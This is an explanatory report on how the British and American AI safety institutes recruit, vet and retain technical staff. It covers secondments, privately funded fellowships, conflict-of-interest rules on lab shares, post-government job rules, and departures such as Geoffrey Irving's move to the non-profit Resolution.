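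A secondment suited both sides. The Taskforce had only a few months before the summit and needed people who had already thought about social effects. Siddarth and Huang were running an organisation and were unlikely to leave it for a permanent civil service job.

British rules also allow secondments from companies. The science ministry had fellowships that encouraged people in industry to spend a year in the public sector, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. But a researcher seconded from a frontier lab would make it harder for the UK's AI Security Institute to show that it tests models independently. Secondments from other governments avoid this problem, and in May 2024 the institute announced plans for secondments to and from its Canadian counterpart.

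Yarin Gal was the Taskforce's research director in a joint post with Oxford. This let Gal keep a university career and gave the Taskforce a leader for part of the week whom it probably could not have hired full-time. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, made a smaller commitment, helping the Taskforce plan its research before the summit.

A fixed-term contract makes someone a civil servant for a limited period, with the same powers as a permanent colleague in the same job. The UK institute's heads of testing and alignment joined on these terms. An American agency could not give this much authority to a professor on an IPA loan, because managing people includes judging their performance, which someone on loan may not do.

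Working with an outside firm requires the least commitment. Heidy Khlaaf, who led Trail of Bits' work with the Taskforce, had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, at OpenAI. The Taskforce therefore got help from someone with frontier lab experience without recruiting them. But the government still needs its own staff to continue the work after the contract ends.

### Are short tours a good idea?

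Short tours attract people who would never apply for a career in government. Gal would have had to leave Oxford to take a full-time permanent post, and an engineer at a start-up may be willing to leave the private sector for one year but not ten. Legislators and agencies also get someone who can question what companies tell them. Moore argues that this makes fellows who understand technology "firmer checks on special interests."

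Frontier AI also changes so quickly that expertise goes out of date. Someone who left a lab in 2023 has not trained any of the leading models of 2026, while someone who has just left one may know about methods that the lab has not published. This is a better argument for rotating experts in training models than experts in testing them, because a permanent employee of the UK institute can keep up by testing new models from several companies.

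Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Bordelon that fellows usually leave within a year or two, before the institution can build up expertise. A team of 100 people on two-year terms has to recruit 50 a year to stay the same size. If each person spends the first three months learning the job and the last three looking for another, the team gets 18 months of full attention from a two-year term and six from a one-year fellowship.

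People on short tours also have reason to think about their next employer. A researcher who hopes to join a lab in six months might hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding about its latest model. Permanent staff can leave for a lab too, but someone whose contract is about to end has to look for another job.

Many temporary staff do not leave by choice. Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could, and blamed tight staff budgets. The Digital Corps avoids much of this loss by giving its fellows a way into permanent jobs. It's unclear whether this would work for frontier researchers, because a graduate who starts at grade 9 can expect several promotions, while an experienced lab researcher would soon reach the federal pay ceiling. The programme is also small. Nextgov's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows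 yet* (2026) compared its 71 graduates with the nearly 20,000 technology employees who left federal roles in 2025.

### The dispute over privately funded fellows

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Horizon and its main early funder, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows, and was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

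Some critics objected to the ideas they thought the fellows would bring. Open Philanthropy was close to the effective altruism movement. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared, like other critics of the movement, that it would distract from existing harms. She also thought licensing would protect the few companies able to comply with it.

Others saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funders had a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected an attempt to hide where the money came from and called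 for full disclosure.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He denied that it wanted to make money and argued that rules for frontier models would burden large companies most, which would help smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the fellowship had no policy goals, did not select for belief in long-term AI risks and did not steer fellows towards particular offices. He did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Several congressional offices said that senior staff directed the fellows' work, or that the senator made the decisions.

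Politico found one document that seemed to conflict with these answers. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. The document suggests that the funder's interests influenced early recruitment, but it doesn't show that fellows took instructions from the funder while in Congress. Politico also didn't show that any fellow had changed a bill against a senator's wishes.

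Lazzaro (2023), summarising Politico's investigation for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. That overstates the secrecy, since Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's website, along with the OpenAI background of Blumenthal's fellow. The link to Open Philanthropy was harder for an outsider to see.

The IPA regulation's list of eligible federal bodies includes the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not the offices of senators or representatives. Congress's own rules probably authorize fellowships in those offices, though Politico wrote that the IPA allowed non-profits like Horizon to pay fellows in Congress as well as in agencies.

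In December, Bordelon reported on another group, six AI fellows in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had provided about 35% of the funding for them. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has run science fellowships for 50 years, chose and placed the fellows. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had proposed the programme and helped raise the money. AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where they worked. Stretton compared the arrangement to banks paying for staff on the Senate Banking Committee. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also disliked corporate funding but considered outside fellowships the least bad option if Congress would not pay for experts itself.

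The objection to company money seems stronger, because the companies had a direct financial interest in the legislation. Keeping them out of selection reduced their control over individual fellows, but AAAS or the fellows might still have wanted to please a funder.

These fellowships continued after the publicity. Horizon has since added its senior level and a separate programme that sends experienced people to work on AI security in the executive branch (Opportunity Desk). Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs. Its funding has become more varied but no more transparent. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The largest gifts it lists for 2024 are $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard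 Charitable. Both pass on money from donors they do not have to name, so outsiders still cannot tell who is paying for many of the fellows.

Zwetsloot had told Politico that offices should ideally have permanent experts and that he hoped fellowships like Horizon's would become unnecessary. Congress has some permanent expertise at GAO, whose science and technology team has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100, according to Transformer. Individual members have been slower to hire. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting an AI fellow for his own staff. He appeared to be the first House member to directly hire someone to work only on AI.

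## How are conflicts of interest and security vetting handled?

Many recruits from frontier labs still own shares in those companies, and some hope to return to them. If a tester with a large stake in a lab reports that its new model is dangerous, the stake may lose value. Both governments therefore have rules about what officials own, which decisions they take part in and where they work next. They also vet recruits before showing them state secrets, and this vetting can exclude people who have no conflict of interest.

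### American rules on shares and outside pay

Federal conflict-of-interest rules rely on disqualification, disclosure and divestiture, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*.

A criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, bars federal employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a government matter that will affect their own finances or those of certain people connected to them, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994). They must recuse themselves from such matters. The Office has advised that an employee who owns shares in a company must avoid any matter with a direct and predictable effect on the company's finances, even if the share price would not move. An official test of an unreleased model could have such an effect, for example by delaying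 the launch.

According to NIST, technical recruits at the US institute disclose their holdings in a confidential report, form OGE-450, within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Ethics officials can then see which companies a researcher should avoid. The criminal bar on conflicts of interest applies from the first day, so a careful recruit asks about their shares before filing.

Small holdings are exempt. In 2002, the government raised the limit for matters affecting an employee's securities from $5,000 to $15,000 (Office of Government Ethics' *67 FR 12443* (2002)). For a matter involving a specific company, the exemption covers only publicly traded shares. An agency can also grant an individual waiver (Office of Government Ethics' *61 FR 66830* (1996)). It must issue the waiver before the employee works on the matter, and it cannot base the waiver on the employee's good character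 (Chan Robles' *5 C.F.R. Subpart C*).

Divestiture means selling the shares. A forced sale can bring a large tax bill, so the government can issue a certificate of divestiture. This lets the employee defer capital gains tax if they put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds. According to the rule reproduced by CustomsMobile, certificates are not available to special government employees, the part-time experts who can keep a company job.

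A separate criminal law, section 209, bans outside employers from topping up a federal salary. This was a problem for the Tech Force, whose partner companies include OpenAI and xAI. Staff on leave from these companies often have unvested shares, which they do not yet fully own and would normally lose by resigning. In March 2026, Justice Department lawyers concluded in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) that such shares could generally keep vesting, because the company had awarded them for earlier work.

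The lawyers considered an employee whose December 2024 award vests in equal quarterly instalments over three years. Four of the 12 instalments would vest during a one-year government term, so the employee would keep a third of the award that they might otherwise lose. New shares awarded during the term could count as illegal pay. The lawyers also advised companies to settle any discretionary awards before deciding whom to nominate.

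The lawyers' conclusion may not help someone on leave from a private frontier lab. They assumed a large, publicly traded company and a fairly junior employee who works on discrete technology projects and stays out of anything affecting that company. They said they had not considered the complications of shares in start-ups.

### A researcher with shares that are hard to sell

Suppose a researcher wants to leave an unlisted frontier lab for the US institute. The researcher has $1.5 million in vested shares and another $1 million that will vest over the next two years.

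The researcher would normally lose the unvested $1 million by resigning. Taking leave might preserve it, but the researcher would still be an employee of a company that the institute tests, and would have to avoid all work affecting that company.

The researcher's $1.5 million in shares is a problem either way. The exemption for small holdings does not apply, because the shares are not publicly traded and are worth 100 times the limit. A waiver is also unlikely, because the agency would have to find that the stake was too small to affect the researcher's integrity, and it is worth more than seven years of the highest salary the institute normally pays.

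The remaining option is to sell the shares. If they cost the researcher $300,000, the gain is $1.2 million and the federal tax at 20% is $240,000. A certificate of divestiture would defer that tax, but the researcher would still need a buyer. Private companies commonly restrict sales of their shares, so the researcher may have to wait for the lab to organise a sale.

Until then, the researcher cannot test the lab's models. If the institute divides its tests equally among four companies, the researcher is excluded from a quarter of the tests. They probably also cannot work on any comparison of all four, since a poor ranking could drive away the lab's customers. The researcher could still build general testing software, but the institute could not use their expertise to examine the models they know best.

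A stock market listing would make shares easier to sell, though perhaps not immediately. After SpaceX's listing in June 2026, agreements with existing shareholders kept some shares off the market until as late as mid-2027, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Someone leaving Google DeepMind can sell shares more easily because Google's parent company has been listed for years.

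### Ian Hogarth's Anthropic stake

Britain relies more on agreements between officials and their departments. The best-documented case is Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic who became chair of the Taskforce in June 2023.

In September 2023, Baroness Stowell, who chaired a House of Lords committee, asked how the government was handling Hogarth's conflicts of interest. The ministry's most senior official, Munby (2023), replied that the Taskforce followed the same procedures as the rest of the department. Munby and Hogarth had reviewed Hogarth's holdings and signed a joint statement on what to do about them, but Munby refused to publish it because it was commercially sensitive.

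The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later published a summary in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Officials had decided that four of his investments fell directly within the Taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture (AI safety), Lakera (AI security) and Stability AI (image generators). Hogarth sold the first three, as well as a stake in the AI company Faculty that the rules did not require him to sell. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged not to profit personally from them.

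The sale price was fixed at the June 2023 value, so Hogarth could not profit from any later rise in Anthropic's value while he was setting up the body that would test its models. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a stake, and not to share confidential information. He could keep working at Plural, his venture capital fund, but could not take part in its investment decisions about companies within the institute's scope.

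The sale cost Hogarth a great deal. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had been worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion. At those valuations, a £10,000 stake would have grown to £2.25 million, or somewhat less after the company issued new shares to other investors. Hogarth called the decision "expensive" but right, and noted that he had a mortgage.

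Hogarth's case shows that Britain can impose strict terms on a prominent appointee, although the public could not verify them at first. It is weaker evidence of how ordinary researchers are treated, because he made his declaration under a code for board members of public bodies. It does not show whether a research engineer who owns OpenAI shares has to sell them.

### Taking a job at a lab afterwards

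The British rules are stricter about jobs taken after leaving government. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* cover civil servants on fixed-term contracts as well as permanent ones, normally for one year after they leave, or two years for members of the senior civil service.

For example, a research engineer who tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic and then gets a job offer from OpenAI must apply to the department and wait for an answer before accepting. The engineer has had official dealings with OpenAI and may have seen commercially sensitive information about Anthropic, and either is enough to require an application. The department can approve the move, impose a waiting period, or bar the engineer from particular work at OpenAI. If no condition would deal with the risk, it can advise against taking the job.

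In practice, the rules may be applied more leniently. Under Cabinet Office guidance, returning to a former profession counts in the applicant's favour, which should help someone who came from an AI lab. A long wait would seriously deter recruits, especially as they might not be paid for it. The department can consider compensation if it has no other suitable work for them, but must consult the Cabinet Office first.

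Since October 2025, the Civil Service Commission has advised on moves by the most senior officials, while departments handle the vast majority of cases, according to the Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025). The Commission took over from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments. *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reports that the committee's former chair, Eric Pickles, had called it "next to useless". The change has little effect on most of the UK institute's researchers because the department handles their applications. Departments publish their advice only for senior civil servants, so outsiders cannot see how often testers move to the labs or on what terms.

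American law is looser about which jobs people can take after leaving government. Federal employees who are negotiating for a job with a lab must stop working on matters that affect it. After they leave, they can never represent the lab to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they played a substantial part. But a researcher can generally leave the US institute and start technical work at a lab immediately. The Tech Force encourages such moves. According to OPM, the program's partner companies help create routes into the private sector for people who finish it.

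### Vetting and foreign researchers

Vetting is meant to find out whether someone can be trusted with sensitive information. Britain has four main levels. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* gives the usual residence requirements, and its September 2026 advert for the misuse red team describes what recruits need.

| Level | Main purpose | Usual UK residence | At the UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
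| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Check identity, right to work, job history and criminal record | No fixed period given | Required before appointment |
| Counter Terrorist Check | Work that could be useful to terrorists | At least 2 recent years | Eligibility strongly preferred |
| Security Check | Regular access to secret material | At least 2 recent years | Required for some roles |
| Developed Vetting | Regular access to top secret material | At least 10 years | Required for some roles |

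The institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but the residence rule is hard to meet on a short contract. An American who moves to London on a two-year contract would usually become eligible for the middle two levels of clearance just as the contract ended. Developed Vetting would take ten years. The rule can also affect British citizens who return after five years at a San Francisco lab, because they have no recent UK residence either.

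Without higher clearance, foreign researchers can still write testing software, study how models behave and try to break through safeguards, provided the particular job does not require vetting. They may also be able to work on an unreleased model, because that is a company's secret rather than the state's. But they normally cannot discuss secret intelligence about a weapons programme or check a model's answers against it. A team might therefore have one researcher who can get a model to explain how to make a pathogen and another, with clearance, who judges how dangerous the explanation is. This works only if the cleared researcher can tell the other enough to improve the test.

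The United States excludes most foreigners at an earlier stage. Since 1976, an executive order has generally limited the competitive service to US citizens and nationals, and only citizens can normally hold a security clearance. Agencies can make exceptions, and NIST can host foreigners as guest researchers, but a British engineer on a work visa at a Californian lab cannot ordinarily join the US institute's staff. For Americans, clearance may be a smaller obstacle at the US institute than it is in Britain, because the US institute leads unclassified evaluations.

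Both systems therefore lose people from a very international field, but the British one loses fewer because it at least gets the researcher's technical work.

### Are the institutes too close to the labs?

Critics can point to people moving steadily between governments and AI companies. Matt Clifford, who helped set up the Taskforce and served on the UK institute's advisory board, joined Anthropic in September 2026 to manage its relations with governments outside North America. A government department had approved his plan to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder that buys Anthropic's technology, on the condition that he stay out of any business where a conflict could arise. He announced his resignation as chair five days after joining Anthropic, under pressure from MPs, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his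 Anthropic job*. Nobody alleged that he had done anything improper.

Sunak, who created the institute, has also taken a role at Anthropic. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the US institute, then replaced him before he had finished joining (The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026)).

Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to be cautious. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, objected to the Tech Force, telling Nextgov/FCW that letting people advise on AI while they held AI shares "would have been a no-go" in that administration (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026).

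Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, argued that strict rules would exclude most of the qualified people. He wrote that nearly everyone the government might recruit from industry for such programmes has substantial deferred pay, and that making them give it up would be "unworkable". In an interview with Fortune (2026), he promised guardrails against conflicts. Kupor has a stake in the question, as he runs the Tech Force and has faced a conflict-of-interest complaint of his own. The watchdog group CREW alleged in *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest* that he had a financial interest in a company he was promoting as a Tech Force partner.

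The case for hiring people who used to work at AI labs is convincing, because a ban on them would have left the British Taskforce with few people who had worked on a frontier model. There is also some evidence that former lab staff are willing to embarrass their old employers, since the UK institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But the institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't check whether it has been as frank about its other findings.

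This argument is much less convincing for shares that a tester still owns. Selling them doesn't make anyone less knowledgeable, although the cost may put some people off. Recusal is a reasonable alternative in a big department, where an engineer on leave from Microsoft can work on a system that has nothing to do with Microsoft. It works badly in an institute that exists to test a handful of companies. After Clifford's appointment, MPs on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government whether any conflict was too serious to manage through recusal (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A tester's large stake in a frontier lab is a good candidate. Both institutes could also easily reduce some of the suspicion by publishing how many of their testers own shares in the labs and how many leave to join one, without naming anyone.

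## Have the British recruits stayed?

Most of the well-known researchers who joined the UK institute in its first year have left. The institute has still grown, through two changes of prime minister and a change of name. It does not seem to publish a turnover rate, so it is unclear how much faster it has hired people than lost them.

### The first research leaders

| Recruit | Role | Started | What happened next | Reason given |
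|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Helped plan research | 2023 | Stepped back by February 2024 | None known |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Research on social harms | Autumn 2023 | Stepped back by February 2024 | None known |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | 2023 | Left by 2026 | None known |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist | April 2024 | Announced departure in May 2026 | Family |
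| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Autumn 2023 | Became vice-chair in autumn 2026 | Personal circumstances |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | By February 2024 | Still in post in June 2026 | Not applicable |

Krueger and Chowdhury stayed only a few months. Krueger's early exit is no surprise, because the job was to help plan research before the November 2023 summit. The AI Security Institute describes Gal as a former research director but does not say when or why the job ended. Gal had kept a post at Oxford throughout, so did not need to find a new employer.

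Leung has stayed in a reduced role. In August 2025 she became Starmer's AI adviser and began splitting her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to the government notice *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI Adviser* (2025). She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 "due to personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She still advises the government on AI security and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Summerfield was still a research director in June 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page.

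### Why Irving left

Irving is the only leaver who has published a long account of the job. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving gave family reasons for moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area and called the institute "my favourite job to date". Hogarth announced the appointment in February 2024, and Irving officially started in April and stayed for about two years.

Irving wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen over that time. Officials tend to give a team more freedom when it uses what it has to get results, as the Civil Service Commission did when it expanded class approvals after the pilot. Peter Wallich's complaints about slow promotion and security clearance don't necessarily contradict Irving's account, since a chief scientist was less likely than a junior engineer to be waiting for a promotion.

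Irving had also changed his mind about where to do safety research. When he left DeepMind, he expected to give up most technical research and advise on policy, because he thought the best safety work needed a lab's models and computing power. He now calls this "a bad take". Some experiments are still easiest at a lab, such as those that need full-scale training runs or complete access to a frontier model's internal workings. But Irving thinks lab researchers too readily assume these experiments matter most, and so neglect other approaches.

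Irving changed his view partly because he saw at the institute how much researchers outside the labs could do. But that view also makes it easier to leave. He values some of the institute's work because it comes from inside the government, and some because it comes from talented people who are independent of the labs, and a well-funded non-profit can offer that independence too.

Irving had some reason to speak well of the institute, because he had agreed to stay on as an adviser and help find new research leaders. The account also leaves out pay. But family reasons are enough to explain a move from London to California, and nothing in the account suggests a quarrel.

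### A new competitor for staff

Irving's departure is a more serious problem for the institute than the loss of one scientist, because members of its alignment team are going with him. He founded Resolution, a non-profit first called Sequent, with two of them, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and with researchers from Timaeus, another non-profit. More of the team are joining. Resolution aims to find principled reasons for confidence that very advanced AI will behave as intended. At the institute, the alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme of grants for outside researchers.

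Resolution's founders said they had not joined a frontier lab because they expected to be freer to raise the alarm from outside if alignment proved very difficult, and because they thought safety research at the labs had narrowed to too few approaches. Neither reason is a complaint about the British government. They seem to have left the institute mainly to build a large organisation devoted to alignment theory, which the institute, with its many other duties, was never going to become.

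They also have the money to do it. The grant described in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* equals nearly two years of the UK institute's whole budget, and Resolution plans to have only 40 to 80 staff within about two years. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the Horizon fellowships early on. Resolution says it pays well above the norm for non-profits and universities, though it won't match the equity that labs offer. It is based in Berkeley but also employs people in London, so a researcher could move from the institute to Resolution without leaving London.

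The founders acknowledge that experienced alignment researchers are scarce and that they may worsen the shortage by recruiting from the same pool as others. The UK institute, whose technical salaries have not risen since 2025, therefore competes with a non-profit as well as the labs for people who care more about the mission than about getting rich.

### What the missing figures would show

Official headcounts do not show how many people have left. In autumn 2023, the science ministry told an MP that the Taskforce had 14 researchers and planned to hire more, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, but the answer did not cover departures. The team grew from 23 researchers in February 2024 to more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026. It could have reached 100 by hiring 80 people and losing three, or by hiring 120 and losing 43.

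Even a turnover rate would need careful reading, because the institute has hired many specialists on two-year contracts. The New York Times reported that some staff call their time there a "tour of duty". A useful figure would separate people who complete their contracts from those who leave early, perhaps because they were unhappy or had a better offer. It would also show how many people stay when their contracts end, which matters more to a team that needs experienced testers.

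Most of the known leavers have gone to non-profits. Besides Wallich and the founders of Resolution, they include Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on the institute's strategy for two years and left to run the Cooperative AI Foundation from October 2026 (Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). None of the six research leaders is known to have left the institute for a frontier lab.

This is weak evidence about everyone else. Non-profits announce their new chief executives, but OpenAI has no reason to announce that it has hired a young engineer from the British government. Without figures on where people go, outsiders can't tell whether the institute is losing its younger staff to the companies whose models they test. They also can't tell whether people leave for money, since nobody has published exit interviews or a staff survey for the institute alone. A survey of the whole ministry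 would not help much, because the institute's technical staff would be a small part of the sample.

### Who runs the institute now

The institute has had three directors. The first, Ollie Ilott, was promoted in August 2025 to interim director general for AI at the science ministry, where his responsibilities included the institute (his government biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*). Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, took over as interim director that autumn (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). In August 2026, Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur who had advised Sunak on AI, became director, UKTN reported.

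Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. He had been at the institute from the beginning, according to the government biography *Nate Burnikell*, although UKTN presented him as a newcomer. He was head of safety at the Foundation Model Taskforce and later led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams. By the end of November, the institute described both men as its directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

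The institute does not appear to have announced a replacement for Irving. In June 2026, it advertised for a chief research officer who would lead it alongside the director, decide its technical priorities and deal directly with the labs. In its *Chief Research Officer* advert, the institute asked for a significant body of original research on frontier AI and offered a salary of £230,000 to £240,000, at least £85,000 more than the top of the ordinary technical scale. It expected the recruit to stay at least one year, though this is not binding. The job is close to Irving's but carries more authority over the organisation.

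In October, the AI Security Institute was also inviting expressions of interest from potential research directors. It may have chosen someone who hasn't started yet, but for now its two named directors are an entrepreneur and a career civil servant. That need not harm its day-to-day testing, which depends on the teams below them. But it may make senior researchers harder to attract, since Irving's reputation had been one of the institute's best recruiting tools.

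### Two changes of prime minister

Labour won the election of July 2024, eight months after Sunak had launched the institute. De Zoete, who had led its creation, left his post as the prime minister's adviser that month, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. But Ilott remained director, and the institute kept recruiting. Starmer's government did not change the institute's name until seven months after the election.

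After Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in 2026, his government created an Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, with its own AI Taskforce, and put Ilott in charge of the taskforce (Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026)). It is unclear which part of government the institute now belongs to. UKTN reported in August that the government had scrapped the science ministry, but at the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of that ministry. The website may be out of date. The institute kept its name, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for it under Starmer, was still AI minister under Burnham.

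### Did the new name narrow the work?

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (Kyle, 2025). In a statement ten days later, he said the new name better reflected what the team had always done (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He said it did not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which other parts of the ministry handled. The institute would work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

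Critics thought the institute's purpose had changed. The AI Now Institute argued in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that the defence partnership was a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, where its weaknesses could be dangerous. When Beaumont arrived from GCHQ that autumn, Hersey (2025) described the appointment as a further step towards security and away from safety in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*. Hogarth answered that the institute had focused on security from the start, Sims reported in Security Matters magazine.

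Hogarth and Kyle were mostly right about the institute's priorities, but "always" overstates it, because in 2023 the Taskforce brought in Chowdhury, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang to study how AI affects society. A researcher who wanted to study biased algorithms had less reason to apply after February 2025.

The institute's other research did not narrow in the same way. In mid-2026, it was still studying alignment, AI's influence on people's views, and how to control models that might be working against their users. The Alignment Project began after the renaming and had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams by June 2026. Ministers would hardly have paid for research on the theory of alignment if they had wanted to confine the institute to hacking and terrorism. Beaumont's appointment was also less of a turning point than it had seemed, since he left within a year and his successor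 did not come from an intelligence agency.

There is little evidence that the new name drove people out. Chowdhury left a year before the change, and Irving stayed for 15 months after it. Irving, Leung and Resolution's founders did not blame the renaming in their public explanations. Irving did write that the opportunities for useful government action had seemed to shrink for some years before expanding "enormously" more recently, but did not say why. Some people may have left quietly or decided not to apply, but we can't tell how many without the missing figures. From what is known, the departures to Resolution threatened the institute's alignment work much more than the renaming did.

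### Why it kept its staff and money

Political support from both main parties probably mattered most. De Zoete had been an aide to the Conservative minister Michael Gove and digital director of the Brexit campaign Vote Leave before advising Sunak. Yet Starmer's government hired him in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment, and the Labour MP Josh Simons publicly welcomed the choice (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). Five months later he was running the institute. Labour would not have put one of the institute's Conservative founders in charge if it had seen the institute as a Conservative project.

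Because the institute was inside a ministry, ministers could fund it or cut its funding without a new law. This explains how they kept it going better than why they wanted to. If Burnham's government did scrap the ministry, the institute's survival is further evidence that the ministry was not what protected it.

National security work gave the institute allies elsewhere in government, including the intelligence agencies and the Home Office. It also suited Labour's emphasis on economic growth. Kyle argued that Britain could not enjoy the wealth expected from AI unless it reduced the risks. This gave a minister who cared mainly about investment a reason to fund testing.

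Permanent civil servants provided continuity at the top. Ilott ran the institute under both Sunak and Starmer, and now leads Burnham's AI Taskforce. Burnikell has worked on AI safety under all three prime ministers. Many of the scientists and engineers lack their job security because they are on temporary contracts.

Britain does not control one of the main attractions of the job, early access to unreleased models. In September 2026, the White House asked the frontier labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The institute regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff "its most critical asset" and want it to depend less on testing models before release. A longer interruption would give those staff a strong reason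 to look for work elsewhere, since a lab can offer them higher pay and a model to study.

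## What happened to the American recruits after January 2025?

The American talent surge collapsed within weeks of Trump taking office, while the UK institute kept growing under two new prime ministers. Most of the American recruits probably left the government in 2025. Some lost their jobs while still on probation, others resigned, and some worked in offices that Trump's appointees took over or closed.

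### Six weeks of cuts

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, froze most federal hiring and renamed the US Digital Service the United States DOGE Service. DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was Elon Musk's cost-cutting initiative.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 and freezes hiring; the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) tells agencies to list their probationary staff |
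| Late January | OPM offers deferred resignation |
| 13–17 February | OPM's deadlines for dismissing probationary staff |
| 14 February | The former Digital Service dismisses dozens of staff |
| 25 February | Another 21 people resign from it |
| 1 March | The General Services Administration (GSA) closes 18F |
| 13 March | Two federal judges order agencies to reinstate probationary staff |
| 3 April | The White House budget office tells agencies to recruit AI specialists |
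| 24 April | Trump changes how probationary periods end |

Employees who accepted deferred resignation agreed to leave by 30 September and could stop working but keep their salary and benefits until then, according to GAO's *Agency Workforce Changes*. The offer email warned that OPM could not give employees "full assurance regarding the certainty of your position". About 144,000 people accepted, TribLive reported. New AI recruits had to choose between several months' pay and a job that might disappear.

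Digital Service staff learned in late January that "the agency you joined no longer exists" and had to interview again, according to Fortune (2025). The office had just over 200 staff. On 14 February it dismissed about 50 of them, according to one of those dismissed, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Dozens of employees at U.S. DOGE Service dismissed* (2025), or about 40, according to the 21 people who resigned 11 days later (Michigan Public, 2025). On either count, dismissals and resignations removed roughly 30% of the staff in under two weeks. Few of those who left can have been surge recruits, since the office had planned to hire only about eight by the end of August 2024.

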